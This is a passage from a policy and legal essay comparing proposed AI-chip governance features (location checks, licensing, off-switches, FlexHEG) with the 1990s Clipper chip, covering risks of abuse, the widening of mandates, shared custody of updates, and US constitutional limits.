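Keeping the features narrow would not stop hostile governments from using Clipper in propaganda. In August 2025, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) cited "the AT&T Clipper chip incident" as a precedent for American surveillance through hardware. It claimed that the US government had wanted the chip in all electronic devices, which the government never proposed. The Chip Security Act was still a bill at the time. Some of the damage to American companies' reputations may therefore come from proposing a feature, however harmless the final version is.

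### Abuse by intruders and officials

Few people used Clipper, so those who warn about abuse have to rely on the Athens, Juniper and Salt Typhoon cases for evidence. They argue that a built-in function gives whoever controls it power over other people's systems, and that intruders or officials will sometimes gain control improperly. They conclude that someone will eventually abuse mandatory features in AI chips.

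The later cases support the claim that intruders sometimes get in. How serious the danger is depends more on what they could do once in control, which some critics do not make clear. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* describes on-chip governance as "at the very least, a government-mandated security vulnerability" in all leading AI hardware, and at worst a way for the government to watch all the computing on those chips. This is a reasonable warning about a FlexHEG or any other feature that examines the computation, but it overstates the danger of a timed location check, which does not need to read the owner's data. Even that check adds some risk, because, as O'Gara and colleagues acknowledge, these mechanisms "unavoidably introduce additional communications channels," which their designers would have to protect.

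The flaw found in Clipper in 1994 let users block the government's access. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* incorrectly states that the flaw allowed unauthorized access through the backdoor, and uses Clipper as evidence that outsiders may take over a governance feature. The evidence for that danger comes from Athens and Juniper, while the Clipper flaw is a warning that owners may defeat such a feature.

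Under a licensing system, theft of the issuer's key would undermine the government's policy but would not harm honest owners. An intruder who shut down the licensing service, however, could eventually stop every chip that depended on it. Clipper had no comparable target, since shutting down its escrow agents would not have interrupted any telephone calls.

Officials could also misuse a feature without breaking into anything. Heim and colleagues warn that control over computing could lead to corruption, help powerful companies influence their regulators and strengthen authoritarian governments. A license issuer could, for example, delay renewals for a company that had criticized the government. Location data offer less scope for misuse, though an official could use them to single out companies for inspection.

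O'Gara and colleagues reply that authoritarian governments already have facial recognition and internet censorship, so it is unclear how much power chip features would add. This is a fair point about surveillance, but neither tool lets a government remotely stop a rival's data center.

AI chips also raise a danger that had no equivalent with Clipper, because a monitoring feature meant to slow a dangerous race between developers could make it worse. If the monitoring system leaked one developer's methods, competitors could copy them and speed up their own work. Even the fear of a leak might make developers hurry.

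### Widening a narrow feature

Officials planned the 1992 telephony bill as a first step toward access to encryption, so opponents of location checks can reasonably ask whether the checks would be a first step too. Once every chip could answer a landmark server, officials might ask for usage reports and then for the power to stop the chips.

Some supporters describe this flexibility as an advantage. O'Gara and colleagues want researchers to create tools that governments "can choose to use (or not use) in the future," and favor mechanisms that can adapt. They suggest that location data could help someone deactivate chips found in countries under export controls, which would turn a tracking system into an off-switch. CNAS lists the issuer's ability to force owners to keep updating their chips as a benefit of offline licensing. Forced updates would help fix security faults, but they would also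 let the issuer install new restrictions. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) describes using one kind of hardware to require evaluations, require developers to share the results, and control how they share and deploy AI models.

Companies might also want to use a feature for more than its original purpose. O'Gara and colleagues note that some customers have linked large numbers of Nvidia's gaming chips to train AI, against the company's terms of service. Nvidia could use a monitoring system that Congress had justified on national security grounds to stop this and sell those customers more expensive chips.

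The second stage of the Chip Security Act could widen the requirement because, according to CSIS, the additional features under study could include limits on a chip's performance. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund responds to the Clipper comparison by pointing out that the bill explicitly forbids backdoors like Clipper's, though the August 2025 draft did not clearly rule out off-switches. The committee's version, as quoted by Rehman, also limits the main requirement to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment, which would make it harder to use the same clause for a feature that nobody could build yet.

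A later Congress could change any of this, but a limit on chip features would still be safer in a statute than in a regulation or a press statement. The FCC extended CALEA to broadband without a new act of Congress, but it did not remove the exemption for encryption that a carrier cannot undo, because Congress had written that exemption into the law.

Heim and colleagues also recommend procedural safeguards, including public comment, inspectors general, whistleblower protections and judicial review. Public comment may not be much of a safeguard, since NIST adopted the Clipper standard despite hostile comments. Courts might be more useful against a mandate than they would have been against Clipper's voluntary standard, because a company forced to redesign its chips could point to a direct cost.

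Open designs would help people notice if the mechanism's scope were widened, but would not prevent it. Anyone could read the new firmware and object, but an owner whose chip stopped working without the update would still have to install it. O'Gara and colleagues also expect chipmakers to resist full openness, since it might reveal trade secrets or help attackers. They suggest publishing how the mechanism works but not the rest of the chip's design.

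Shared custody offers stronger protection. A chip could refuse any update not signed by several independent parties. Clipper shows that having more than one party does not ensure independence, since both of its escrow agents belonged to the executive branch. The protection also depends on how many signatures an update needs. Suppose five governments each hold a signing key. If an update needs three signatures, any three governments can expand the feature over the objections of the other two. If it needs all five, any one government can block an expansion, but also an urgent security fix.

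Heim and colleagues describe a related idea, a "start switch" that would require several parties to approve a risky training run. They call the idea speculative and compare it to nuclear weapon locks that require more than one authorized person.

The hardware can also limit what a feature does. Petrie's security blocks count operations and check licenses, and no firmware update could make them read an owner's data. The conditions for getting a license are much harder to limit. An issuer could at first require only the chip's location, then the user's identity, and later a copy of the model, without any change to the hardware. Shared custody of updates would not prevent this unless the same parties also had to approve changes to the conditions.

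Deciding in advance what justifies these features would help. Heim and colleagues would reserve preventive controls for harms too large to compensate for afterwards, such as a catastrophe or a serious threat to national security, and would leave ordinary misuse of AI to be penalized after it happens. This would give legislators and judges a standard to apply, though it would not physically stop a government from widening a feature's use.

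### Constitutional limits in the United States

The Constitution could restrict a broader mandate even if Congress supported it. The most detailed analysis is *Compute Monitoring* (Lu 2025), a note in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*. It examines laws that would make cloud companies report on customers who train AI models, such as a rule the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that would have covered foreign customers training certain large models. Its conclusions therefore apply to chip features only by analogy.

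The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches by the government, but it does not normally cover searches that a private company makes for its own reasons. Several federal appeals courts have held that internet companies act privately when they choose to scan for child sexual abuse images, even though the law requires them to report what they find. Lu expects courts to be less accommodating if a law forces a cloud company to examine data it would otherwise have left alone. The company might then count as a government agent. A monitoring feature that exists only because Congress required it would probably raise the same problem.

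The customer must also have a reasonable expectation of privacy. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that people have no such expectation in the telephone numbers they dial, because they give those numbers to the telephone company. Lu reasons that records of how much computing a customer bought or used are similar and probably unprotected. The encrypted data and models on the servers would probably still be protected.

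The law on this is unsettled. The legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued that encryption cannot create a right to privacy, because it resembles writing in a foreign language, which the Fourth Amendment has not traditionally protected. Lu answers that encryption is more like a lock, and that the Supreme Court has since given more weight to the scale and sensitivity of digital data. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), for example, the Court protected records of where a person's cell phone had been.

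*Carpenter* probably offers little help to a chip owner who objects to location checks, because a chip normally stays in one data center, whereas a phone's movements can reveal much of a person's private life. Location verification and simple metering therefore look relatively safe under the Fourth Amendment. A FlexHEG that reported what a model could do would be closer to examining its content.

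Lu also considers the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. The government can usually require a business to disclose uncontroversial facts if reporting them is not too burdensome. The time and size of a training run are probably facts of this kind. A court might be stricter about a requirement to report whether a model might help criminals, because that judgment is partly an opinion.

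Lu's boldest claim is that forcing cloud companies to write decryption tools would probably be unconstitutional. Lu argues that their encryption expresses a public commitment to privacy, and that a law making them undermine it would compel them to send the opposite message. The question arose in 2016, when the FBI wanted Apple to write software to unlock an iPhone used by a shooter, but the FBI got into the phone another way before the courts could decide.

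The precedents give this claim limited support. In Bernstein's case, an appeals court issued the best-known ruling that encryption code is speech, but later withdrew it. Another appeals court reached a similar conclusion in *Junger v. Daley*. Both cases involved academics who wanted to share code, not companies that refused to write it. Courts also distinguish code that expresses ideas from code that only performs a function.

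If a law made Nvidia write tracking firmware, the company could try a version of Lu's argument, since it has publicly promised that its chips have no backdoors. It would have a harder case than Apple, because a location check does not decrypt anything. If the Commerce Department accepted audits instead, Nvidia might not have to write any code.

Lu recommends considering on-chip features because a chip that reported only how much computing its owner had used, and where, could spare cloud companies from looking at customers' data. Lu does not treat these features as a new form of Clipper, but this argument for them weakens the more they reveal beyond usage and location.

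Lu does not discuss off-switches. An off-switch can disable a chip without revealing anything, so an owner would probably have to argue that the government had seized property or denied a fair hearing. Many owners could not make a Fourth Amendment argument anyway. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990) that the amendment did not apply when American agents searched a foreigner's property abroad, and the Chip Security Act is about exported chips. A data center company in Malaysia would have to rely mainly on its contract, its own government and the design of the chip for protection.
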